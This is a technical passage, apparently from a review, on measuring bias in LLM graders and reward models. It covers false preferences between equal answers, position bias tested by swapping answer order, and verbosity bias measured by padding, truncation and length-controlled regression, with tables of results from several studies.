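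Usami and colleagues also included pairs with the same required elements in different wording. Choosing either answer in such a pair is a false preference. Qwen2.5-14B had false preferences in 99.2% of these comparisons but also detected one-step differences at least 75% of the time. A sensitivity test alone would have made it look excellent. (False preferences can follow an answer or its slot, a distinction that belongs with position bias.)

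Qwen2.5-32B did better, with false preferences in 25.8% of comparisons. Usami and colleagues then told it to declare a tie whenever answers differed only in wording, style, fluency or length:

| Qwen2.5-32B | Original prompt | Strict tie prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False preferences between equal answers | 25.8% | 0% |
| One-step differences: chose the better answer | 94% | 50% |
| One-step differences: declared a tie | 6% | 50% |
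| One-step differences: chose the worse answer | 0% | 0% |
| Five-step differences: chose the better answer | 100% | 100% |

The strict prompt removed every false preference, but it turned almost half of the correct choices on one-step pairs into ties. The grader had made no wrong choices on those pairs under the original prompt.

A simple model can account for both changes. Suppose the grader estimates the gap in quality between two answers with random error, and declares a tie unless the estimate exceeds a threshold in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed and the grader wrongly prefers one answer in 25.8% of equal pairs, the threshold is 1.13 standard deviations of the error. For the estimate to exceed that threshold 94% of the time, a one-step difference in quality must equal about 2.69 standard deviations.

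Now raise the threshold to 2.69. The grader detects one-step differences exactly half the time, and the predicted rate of false preferences is 0.7%, or about one in the 120 comparisons. The observed number was zero. The model thus reproduces the strict results by moving only the threshold, with no change in how well the grader discriminates between better and worse answers. (With zero in 120, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so a modest change in discrimination remains possible.)

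A tester who measured only false preferences would have concluded that the strict prompt fixed the grader. Whether the strict prompt helps depends on how the grader is used. Someone who wants to claim publicly that one system beats another may accept missed differences in return for fewer false preferences. In training, a grader that scores small improvements as ties can't reward them.

The ladder measures only the items on its checklist, but real answers also differ in clarity and depth. Usami and colleagues tested three open-weight graders, all several generations old, and tried the strict prompt on one. The percentages may not apply to current graders, but any test that allows ties involves the same trade-off.

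### Cost and disputed labels

Writing a contrast set takes more work than labeling an answer. Gardner and colleagues' experts needed one to three minutes for most edits, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, and about 15 minutes each for edits to grammatical analyses. Checking adds to the work. Liu and colleagues kept fewer than 200 of 519 chat prompts for RM-Bench after people verified both the correct answers and the inserted errors. Existing answer keys or unit tests, as in JudgeBench, greatly reduce the work, but only for questions with checkable answers. Mechanical edits can also help. Soumik, for example, cut answers short in 25 pairs to see whether graders would prefer the complete version.

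A contrast set also needs correct labels, whereas an invariance test only requires that two versions deserve the same grade. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels by collecting verdicts from 114 models on about 21,000 benchmark items. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel flagged the items for which the opposite pattern fitted better. They flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench and 14% of the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, but only 3% of RM-Bench's hard mathematics pairs.

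The hard chat pairs are vulnerable to mislabeling because of how Liu and colleagues built them. The "correct" answer is a forced summary averaging 40 tokens, while the other answer can be ten times as long and contains an error. If the error is minor, the longer answer may be more useful. If all the flagged labels were wrong, a perfect grader would score only about 68% on these pairs.

However, a bias shared by the strong models would produce the same pattern. If they all favoured detailed answers, they would all reject the concise one, and the method would flag a correct label. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 review the items, and it classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. But they acknowledge that GPT-5.4 could share the bias. The low figure for mathematics suggests that style alone doesn't sway strong models when an answer is plainly wrong. I would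 leave the 32% out of any headline result until people have checked those pairs.

High scores need checking too. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included these items or close variants, but Land and Bikel could not confirm this without access to that data.

### Training graders on contrasting pairs

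The same kind of pair can serve as training data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., October 2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to decide whether an answer meets one criterion, such as containing no hallucination. For each labelled answer, one DeepSeek model wrote a counterpart that should receive the opposite label. Another DeepSeek model compared the two answers in both orders, and the pair entered the training data only if both verdicts matched the intended labels.

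The table shows macro-F1 averaged over six criteria. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passing and failing answers. All versions graded single answers in the test.

| Training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Contrasting pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single labelled answers only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

Adding the pairs improved results by 2.5 points, while pairs alone did little. The gain was largest for hallucination, at 4.7 points. For safety leakage it was 0.9 points, which is within the usual variation between runs. The test items came from the same six datasets as the training items, so the result shows better accuracy on familiar material, not necessarily less directional bias. Training could even add a bias, because the checking model did not look for off-target changes. For example, if the failing answers tended to be shorter, the grader could learn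 to penalise short answers.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that risk more directly. Its grader first lists the differences between two answers and labels each one material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length. It then derives its criteria from the material differences. During training it receives a reward only when its verdict is correct, and the reward is larger when its listed differences and criteria match reference evidence taken from verified examples. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, against 74.4% for the best other grader in the comparison. On the chat section it scored 73.1%, against 54.2% for that same grader. The graders also had different training data, so the method may not account for the whole difference in scores.

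## Position bias

Order is the easiest attribute to isolate, because a tester can change it without altering a word of either answer. The standard check is the swap test, in which the grader compares the same two answers twice, once in each order.

### The swap test

The grader chooses a slot, and the tester has to translate that into an answer. "First" means A in one order and B in the other. A grader that returns "first" both times has therefore contradicted itself, while one that returns "first" and then "second" has chosen A both times. If the grader may also declare a tie, there are nine possible combinations, which fall into six outcomes:

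| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Outcome | Slot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | A both times | 0 |
| Second | First | B both times | 0 |
| First | First | Front slot twice | +1 |
| Second | Second | Back slot twice | −1 |
| Tie | Tie | Tie both times | 0 |
| Tie in one order, a choice in the other | | One-sided choice | +½ (front) or −½ (back) |

Consistency is the share of pairs with the same outcome in both orders, whether that is A, B or a tie. Signed slot preference is the average slot score, which is positive if the grader leans towards the first slot and negative if it leans towards the second.

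Like a flip rate, consistency doesn't show a direction. A grader with a consistency of 70% could have a slot preference of zero or of −0.30, depending on how its contradictions split between the slots.

A noisy grader with no slot preference is equally likely to contradict itself by choosing the front slot twice or the back slot twice, so the exact McNemar test applies directly to the counts of these two outcomes.

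The usual swap test also doesn't separate position bias from label bias. Most prompts call the first answer "A" and the second "B", so an apparent preference for the second position could equally be a preference for the letter B. To tell them apart, the tester can run both orders again with the letters exchanged.

### Three graders on the same summaries

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) ran the swap test on pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 articles. Three graders had to reply with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. The table shows the number of pairs on which they gave contradictory answers.

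| Grader | Front slot twice | Back slot twice | Other contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The last column most likely contains one-sided choices, since no other kind of contradiction is possible when every reply is valid.

Claude Haiku 4.5's split of 1 to 794 is too lopsided to need a significance test. If the counts cover the whole main sample of 1,000 pairs, the model gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 9% of them. The single-letter reply format may have contributed to this bias, because it left the graders no room to reason before choosing.

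DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a closer case. The probability of 38 or fewer heads in 106 coin tosses is 0.0023, so the two-sided exact test gives p = 0.005. But the preference is small. Over 1,000 pairs, it is (38 − 68)/1,000, or −3 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −5 to −1, leaving out the one-sided choices.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call this grader "effectively position-invariant", because their statistical model gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash an order term of −0.11, with an interval that includes zero. But their method can underestimate such terms. When they simulated a grader with an order term of 2.0, the method estimated it at 1.40. The direct count is therefore probably the better guide, although the coin-toss test treats the 1,000 pairs as independent when they come from 100 articles, about ten from each. If the slot scores within an article had a correlation of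 about 0.13 or more, the result would no longer be significant.

### Why identical answers can hide a slot preference

Two other 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether position bias still matters. Usami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's choice between equally good answers depended almost entirely on the order in which they appeared, while Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in five larger models and called it negligible.

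Usami and colleagues gave each grader 60 pairs of answers that contained the same required elements in different words. The table shows the results of swapping the order within each pair.

| Grader | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One-sided choice | Tie twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 97% of the preferences were positional and 3% were stable. A grader that tossed a coin for every verdict would choose the same slot twice on about half of the pairs, so noise can't explain 58 out of 60. It could explain Qwen2.5-14B's nearly even split. (The count of same-slot pairs adds front and back together, so it doesn't show which slot each grader preferred.)

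Soumik instead put the same text in both slots. Each of the five graders judged 50 such pairs, with ties allowed. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second, so a score of 0.04 means a net difference of two pairs.

A grader that favours one slot when texts differ can still declare a tie when they are identical. Usami and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on empty answers, blank spaces and identical texts, and it declared no preference in any of 120 verdicts. But when equally good answers were worded differently, it never declared a tie in both orders. A test that used only identical texts would have shown no position bias in this grader. The same test would have detected bias in Llama-3.1-8B, which expressed a preference in two thirds of its 120 verdicts on the same inputs.

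Soumik's other results suggest that the easy test missed a preference for the first slot there too. On 400 pairs of real answers from MT-Bench, Soumik compared a single verdict with a rule that keeps a verdict only if it stays the same after the answers are swapped, and otherwise records a tie. Without a slot preference, the rule should remove roughly as many verdicts for the first answer as for the second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it removed 34 verdicts for the first answer (from 214 to 180) and 8 for the second (from 174 to 166). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it removed 28 and 6. The exact test gives p < 0.001 for both models. The other three graders also lost more first-slot verdicts, though less clearly: 22 against 11 for Claude Sonnet 4, 48 against 30 for GPT-4o and 30 against 23 for Llama 3.3-70B.

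This calculation assumes that the first call of the swap test gave the same verdicts as the single-verdict run, which is likely but not certain at the low temperature Soumik used. It also shows only a modest lean, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34 and 8 amount to a net preference of at most 6.5 percentage points for the front slot. Soumik's graders had some position bias on real answers, but far less than Llama-3.1-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5 had in the other two studies. Identical texts hid part of this bias, and the choice of models probably explains most of the remaining disagreement between the studies.

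The effect of position bias also depends on how close the answers are in quality, because a slot preference decides the verdict only if it outweighs the difference between them. Llama-3.1-8B picked the better answer in 61% of verdicts when that answer had one more required element than the other, but in all 20 verdicts when it had five more. A benchmark with obvious winners can therefore make a biased grader look consistent. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied this variation in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, summarise that study as showing that sensitivity to order varies with the grader, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

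A useful swap test should use different texts of similar quality, taken from the kind of material the grader will be used on. Identical texts are still a quick first check, because if the grader fails on them, no further test is needed.

### Frontier graders on close comparisons

Larger and newer models also show position bias. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight graders, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on chatbot answers that contained an advertisement. The two versions in each pair had the same answer and product but put the advertisement in different places. The graders answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly, and could declare a tie.

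When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the versions, 31.4% of verdicts changed on average, and 24.4% changed for the most stable grader. The versions were very similar, so the rates should be lower for answers that differ more. The measure also counts a change from a tie to a choice as an error and includes ordinary run-to-run noise.

The swap rate doesn't show which position a grader favors, but another of their results suggests a direction. They measured each grader's agreement with people separately for pairs in which people preferred the first version and pairs in which people preferred the second. When the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 44% of the human choices for the first version and 63% of those for the second. Seven of the eight graders agreed with people more often when people preferred the second version, with and without the label. Llama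 4 Maverick agreed more often when people preferred the first.

A preference for the back slot would produce this pattern, but so could the order of the versions in the held-out pairs. All eight graders saw the same pairs, and most of them strongly favoured versions with the advertisement at the end of the answer. If those versions happened to come second more often, most of the graders would show the pattern without any slot preference. The front-twice and back-twice counts would distinguish the two explanations.

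### What using both orders repairs

The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. One method averages them, counting a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Another keeps the verdict only if both orders agree and records a tie otherwise. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) used this second method for student essays. With either method, a grader that always picks the same slot gives neither answer an advantage.

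The contradictory pairs still contain little information. A tie that comes from two contradictory verdicts shows only that this grader could not separate the answers, not that they are equally good. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, the second rule would remove the bias, but it would also turn at least 908 comparisons into ties and remove most of the reason for running the grader.

Whether these extra ties help depends on the labels the grader is compared with. On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, Soumik found that the rule raised all five graders' agreement with people by about 1 to 5 percentage points. On LLMBar, every pair has a correct winner, so a tie always counts as wrong, even when the grader's first verdict was right. The rule lowered agreement there for all five graders, and GPT-4o fell from 73.4% to 62.3%.

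Randomizing the order is a remedy that takes less computation when only the overall result matters. Shibata and Miyamura drew 5,000 ordered pairs of essays at random for each essay topic and used the verdicts to score every essay. Reversing the order changed between 10% and 51% of verdicts, depending on the model and the dataset, but correcting for order made little difference to agreement with human scores. The largest improvement was for Mistral-7B, the least consistent grader, whose agreement rose from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell slightly in some cases.

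This is probably because every essay already appeared in both slots about equally often, against many opponents. The slot bonus then acts much like noise in an essay's score. The bonus still affects each verdict, so random order is a poor substitute for the swap test when a single comparison matters, such as a choice between two candidate answers.

Using both orders doesn't correct biases that belong to the answers themselves. A longer answer is equally long in either slot.

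### Estimating an order term

A Bradley–Terry model turns wins and losses into a score for each answer, or for each system that writes answers. Cai and colleagues give every grader an order term, b, alongside these scores. If s_A and s_B are the grader's scores for the two answers, the log-odds that it chooses A are

- s_A − s_B + b when A comes first
- s_A − s_B − b when B comes first

The term b is positive when the grader favors the front slot and negative when it favors the back. Adding the two lines and halving gives the difference between the scores, while subtracting them and halving gives b.

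Suppose a grader chooses A 95% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when B does. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0, so s_A − s_B and the order term b both equal 1.47. If b were zero, the grader would choose A 81% of the time, but averaging the two orders gives only 72.5%. Both methods show that the grader prefers A, but averaging makes the preference look weaker. Cai and colleagues point out that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model when b is not zero. The difference matters when measuring how far apart two systems are, or when combining graders with different slot preferences.

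If the grader sees each pair of answers in only one order, the data may not separate the front-slot bonus b from the scores. For example, a company might always show its new models' answers first and compare them only with answers from its old models. Only the new models' answers then get the bonus, so it looks exactly like an improvement in those models.

Showing just one pair in both orders is enough, in principle, to separate position bias from the answers' scores, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the answers. Cai and colleagues prove that some designs work even if no pair appears twice. Suppose the grader sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. If s is an answer's score and b is the effect of being shown first, the log-odds of the grader preferring the first answer are s_A − s_B + b, s_B − s_C + b and s_C − s_A + b. The scores cancel in the sum, leaving 3b. This calculation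 relies on the model being right, whereas a direct swap test only requires counting verdicts.

To handle ties, Zhang and colleagues add a third option to the model. Its strength varies from pair to pair and doesn't affect the odds between the two answers. Their order term enters the log-odds twice, so GPT-4o-mini's term of −0.57 shifts the log-odds by −1.14. When GPT-4o-mini chooses one of two equally good summaries, their model predicts that it will choose the one shown first 24% of the time. The prediction is 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose term is −2.35.

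To test the approach on real data, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 graders, with every pair judged in both orders. They then took five order-sensitive graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept a selection in which only 5% of the comparisons had the order swapped. A model that ignored order predicted human preferences much worse on this selection, and worse still after they added eight artificial graders that responded only to position. The models with order terms stayed stable.

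A single order term averages over all tasks, so opposite biases can cancel, and the tester should estimate it separately for each type of task. The model also can't recover preferences that the verdicts don't show. If a grader picks the second slot whatever it contains, its order term will be large and the scores for the answers will be close to guesswork. The grader's probabilities may help, if they are available. For example, if a grader picks the second slot with 99% probability in one order and 80% in the other, it prefers the answer that was second when the probability was 99%.

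### Rubrics and longer lists

Even when a grader scores only one answer at a time, its prompt lists the rubric's criteria in some order, and the scale may run from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1. If the grader gives all its scores in one reply, it reads the earlier scores before producing the later ones, so a low score for accuracy might lower the score for clarity.

Swapping the answers being graded can't reveal whether a grader's earlier scores influence its later ones. In *LLMAdBench*, for instance, the six questions kept the same order in both runs, with overall preference last, so any influence of the grader's first five judgments on the sixth would be present in both. A test for this effect has to keep the graded answer fixed and change the order of the criteria. The paired difference is then a criterion's score when it comes last minus its score when it comes first. Asking about each criterion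 in a separate call removes the influence of earlier scores but requires more calls.

The number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of criteria or answers in a list. Three items have 6 orders, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. Running every order is impractical for long lists, so the tester has to choose a few.

Rotating the list of answers, by moving the first answer to the end each time, controls for position better than reversing it. Reversing a list of five leaves the third answer in third place, so any bonus or penalty for the middle slot remains in full. Five rotations put each answer in each slot exactly once. If the grader ranks all five answers every time and has no position bias, the average rank in each slot should be 3, however good or bad the individual answers are. An average of 2.2 for the first slot would mean that coming first improves an answer's rank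 by 0.8 places. Averaging each answer's ranks over the five rotations cancels this effect if the slot bonus is the same for every answer.

Rotation hardly changes which answers are neighbours. In the rotations of A, B, C, D and E, answer B comes directly after A in four of the five lists. If A is very poor and makes whatever follows it look good, B keeps that advantage. For an even number of items, a more careful design avoids this. These four orders of four items put every item in every slot once, and every item directly after every other item once:

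1. A, B, D, C
2. B, C, A, D
3. C, D, B, A
4. D, A, C, B

For longer lists, a few dozen random orders are simpler and spread both kinds of effect roughly evenly.

Splitting the list into pairs avoids the problem of many slots but takes more calls. Ten answers form 45 pairs, which take 90 calls to compare in both orders, while a full set of rotations takes ten. Pairs also let the tester count how often the grader picks whichever answer comes first in both orders, and how often it picks whichever comes second.

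## Verbosity bias

Length is harder to isolate than order because lengthening an answer means adding words. The new words may improve the answer by adding information or make it worse by repeating existing content, so no edit changes only the length.

In ordinary answers, length and content usually rise together. The paper on AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that matches answers by length, splits an answer's win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises that paper as finding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

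Testers have dealt with verbosity bias by comparing graders with people on natural answers, using regression to adjust for length, or padding answers with words that add nothing.

### Natural answers, with people as the yardstick

The simplest design counts how often a grader prefers the longer of two existing answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

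Calling this a bias assumes that the long and short answers were equally good on average. Saito and colleagues point out that the longer ones may simply have been better, so they ran a second experiment with human choices as the standard. They took pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful assistant, and counted every disagreement with those people as an error. Their measure is

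verbosity bias = (error rate when people chose the shorter answer) − (error rate when people chose the longer one)

Of the two equally accurate graders in the example near the start, the leaning one would score 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 and the even one 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, though both models are long out of date.

A positive score doesn't prove that a grader prefers longer answers more than people do, although Saito and colleagues conclude this about GPT-4. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a grader also chooses it 60% of the time but at random. The grader disagrees with people on 60% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 40% of the others. Its score is the difference, 0.20, even though it chooses longer answers as often as people do. Comparing the two shares directly (60% and 60%) avoids this problem.

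Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also ignores how much longer one answer is than the other. A grader could be biased toward longer answers when the difference is small and toward shorter ones when it is large, and still score near zero.

### Adjusting for length by regression

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A GPT-4 Turbo grader gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better, and the average is the chatbot's win rate. Chatbots could raise their win rates just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. Its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

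Their remedy is a regression that predicts the grader's preference from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The number φ measures how strongly length affects this chatbot's results. The tanh function levels off, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what it would have been if both answers had been equally long.

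With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a much narrower range. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The method assumes that the other two terms capture every difference in quality that correlates with length. If a chatbot writes more on the questions it knows more about, the regression attributes some of that knowledge to length and removes it from the score. The concise version may still have scored below 50% because it left out useful content or because the correction was incomplete, and the regression can't separate these two explanations.

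Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit the assumption. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only strong answers of about the baseline's length. The cut answers were terrible but also extremely short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

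A length-controlled win rate is a chatbot's score corrected for the length of its answers. It doesn't show whether the grader was wrong to prefer the longer answers, because the same correction would apply if every extra word had been useful.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) later used a similar approach to measure the graders themselves. Its measure, based on length differences, showed a verbosity bias of at most 0.010 in all 21 graders tested on MT-Bench. The paper warns against generalising from this because it used only one grading prompt and one definition of the bias. In natural answers, a grader's penalty for rambling could also cancel out a bias toward length.

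### Padding and truncation

The third design adds words on the assumption that they contain no new information and do no other harm. An early version by Zheng and colleagues repeated items in lists. Saito and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the repetitive list more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it less than 10% of the time.

Soumik used three sets of pairs. In 50 padded pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so the right verdict was a tie. In 25 truncated pairs, a program cut a full answer from about 485 words to about 182, and the right verdict was the full answer. The third set compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a format for headings, bullet points and bold text.

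The length and markdown scores in the table are the share of verdicts for the longer or markdown-formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

| Grader | Preference for longer answer | Chose full over truncated | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
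| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Llama's score means it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one across the 50 pairs. For Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exact test gives p < 0.01 however many ties there were. Claude's score means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one. If Claude declared no ties, the split was 28 to 22 and p is about 0.5, so its preference for shorter answers could easily be chance.

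The truncated pairs show that none of the graders simply prefers short answers. They are less informative about the three graders that favour length, because a grader that only counted words would also choose the full answer every time. The full answer was also always in the first slot, so a grader that always picked that slot would have scored 100%.

#### Coding verdicts by length

In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer text was in slot A in 34 pairs and in slot B in 16. Counting every verdict for slot A as a preference for length would give a grader that always picks the longer text a score of (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36 instead of +1.00. A grader that always picks slot A would score +1.00 even though it does not respond to length.

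Soumik therefore checked which text was actually longer in each pair and coded the verdicts accordingly. The table uses the resulting figures. The paper still includes the claim that all five graders preferred the shorter version, which contradicts the corrected results and is probably left over from an earlier analysis.

Coding by length doesn't remove slot effects completely. A grader that always picks slot A would still score +0.36, because the longer text was in slot A more often. Soumik's graders favoured the first slot only slightly on real answers, so the distortion is probably small, but judging every pair in both orders would have removed it. The 16 reversed pairs are also a poor test of padding, because the original is the longer text in them.

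The grading prompt also affected the scores. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A length bias measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model with a different prompt.

### Which answer to pad

Soumik's padded pairs were meant to be equal in quality. When one answer is better than the other, the result depends on which one the tester pads. A grader biased toward padding will make more mistakes when the worse answer is padded, while a grader biased against it will make more when the better answer is padded. If the tester pads only the worse answer, a grader biased against padding will look robust.

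CALM padded only the worse answer. GPT-4o's small drop in unchanged verdicts on that test therefore says little about whether it penalises length.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated CALM's test in October 2026 but padded each answer in turn instead of only one. They used 500 questions on mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. They measured how much more often the verdict changed after padding than when they sent the same prompt again. They called the result a bias only if the 95% interval for this difference lay entirely above 5 percentage points.

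All five graders from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding on the better answer, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same prompt, rewarded padding. Of eight graders that return probabilities without writing text, such as JEV, three also penalized padding on the better answer.

The bias thus seems to have reversed between old and new graders. The Gemini and Llama models in Soumik's study, which rewarded padding, fall between the two groups in age. But that study used a shorter prompt that didn't mention length, so the results aren't directly comparable.

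Some of the new graders' changed verdicts may be fair. The better answers in this test were better because they were clearer, and padding makes a text less clear. For example, one question asks for the price of a pen. The better answer originally gave the calculation in three plain sentences, but after padding it ended with "it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1". The worse answer ended with "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude". Some readers might well prefer the worse answer to the padded one. Lukassen and colleagues had no people compare the padded answers, so it is unclear whether the new graders were wrong.

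### Reward models that favour brevity

*One Bias After Another* avoids part of this problem by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. For each school mathematics question, Llama-3.1-8B produced a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). It then rewrote the correct answer more verbosely, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

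| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. Its 83.7% comes from its preference for long answers. The four newer models prefer shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and the paper suggests that this curation overcorrected.

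The rewriting model was fairly small, and any mistakes it added to the longer explanations would justify lower scores. The paper's correction offers some evidence that length itself matters. The method finds a direction in a model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise correct answers, then removes that direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose answers then rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. But the direction comes from the same kind of rewrites, so it may also represent other features they share.

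Testing only on natural answers would have wrongly suggested that at least one of these models prefers longer answers. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised the verbose versions of correct answers, but its scores on the benchmark RewardBench2 had a positive rank correlation with length (0.27). The longer answers on RewardBench2 may have been better.

Reber and colleagues found the same kind of gap with RATE, which compares two LLM rewrites of each answer instead of the originals. In the reward models they tested, naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's. They suggest that length bias in reward models "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. One model, NCSOFT, was designed to reduce several biases in another, FsfairX, including length bias. Its improvement on length was smaller when measured with RATE than with the naive comparison.

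Their paper prints eight sample answers to questions from an internet forum, four long and four short, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. The long originals average 0.123 and the short ones 0.109, so the naive effect of length is 0.014. The double-rewrite differences average only 0.002. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but one of them shows how the naive and double-rewrite results can differ. A short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174. But GPT-4o had also tidied up the list, and when it shortened the text again, the score fell only to 0.163, so about three quarters of the apparent gain from length remained.

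RATE doesn't isolate length perfectly either. If the longer rewrites contain more information, the second rewrite doesn't cancel that difference, so RATE's estimate includes any reward for added content. RATE also averages over answers, so it could miss a model that penalises padding in some answers and rewards detail in others.

To test RATE on length, Reber and colleagues used a classifier that only rates how positive a film review is, so length should not affect its scores. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate of length's effect changed with the selection, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

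### Length compared with formatting

Most of the graders Soumik tested were more sensitive to formatting than to length. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for markdown was three times its preference for longer text, and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but slightly disfavoured padding. The paper says that formatting had the larger effect in every model, but its own figures for Llama are +0.40 for formatting and +0.44 for length.

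The measured bias sizes depend on how strong the edits were. Soumik nearly tripled the average length, and a milder or more extreme expansion might have changed the ranking. The formatting scores are more reliable because the graders scored those pairs in both orders.

Some of the preference for markdown may be justified. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, where layout can help, but had no net preference in creative writing. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because it used only two people, one of them Soumik, but the gap for Gemini is too wide for readability alone to explain.

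Formatting also complicates the tests of length. Detailed answers often have more headings and lists, so a grader that responds only to formatting will seem to favour length in natural answers. A regression with only a length term will also attribute the effect of formatting to length. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can take extra terms for other features, but the tester has to identify those features first. Padding an answer with plain prose avoids the problem because it leaves the formatting unchanged.

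### When a preference for length is legitimate

Saito and colleagues found that people also prefer longer answers in HH-RLHF. They argue that a grader standing in for people only needs to match their verdicts, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful. They add that a grader should take length into account, unlike attributes such as race or gender.

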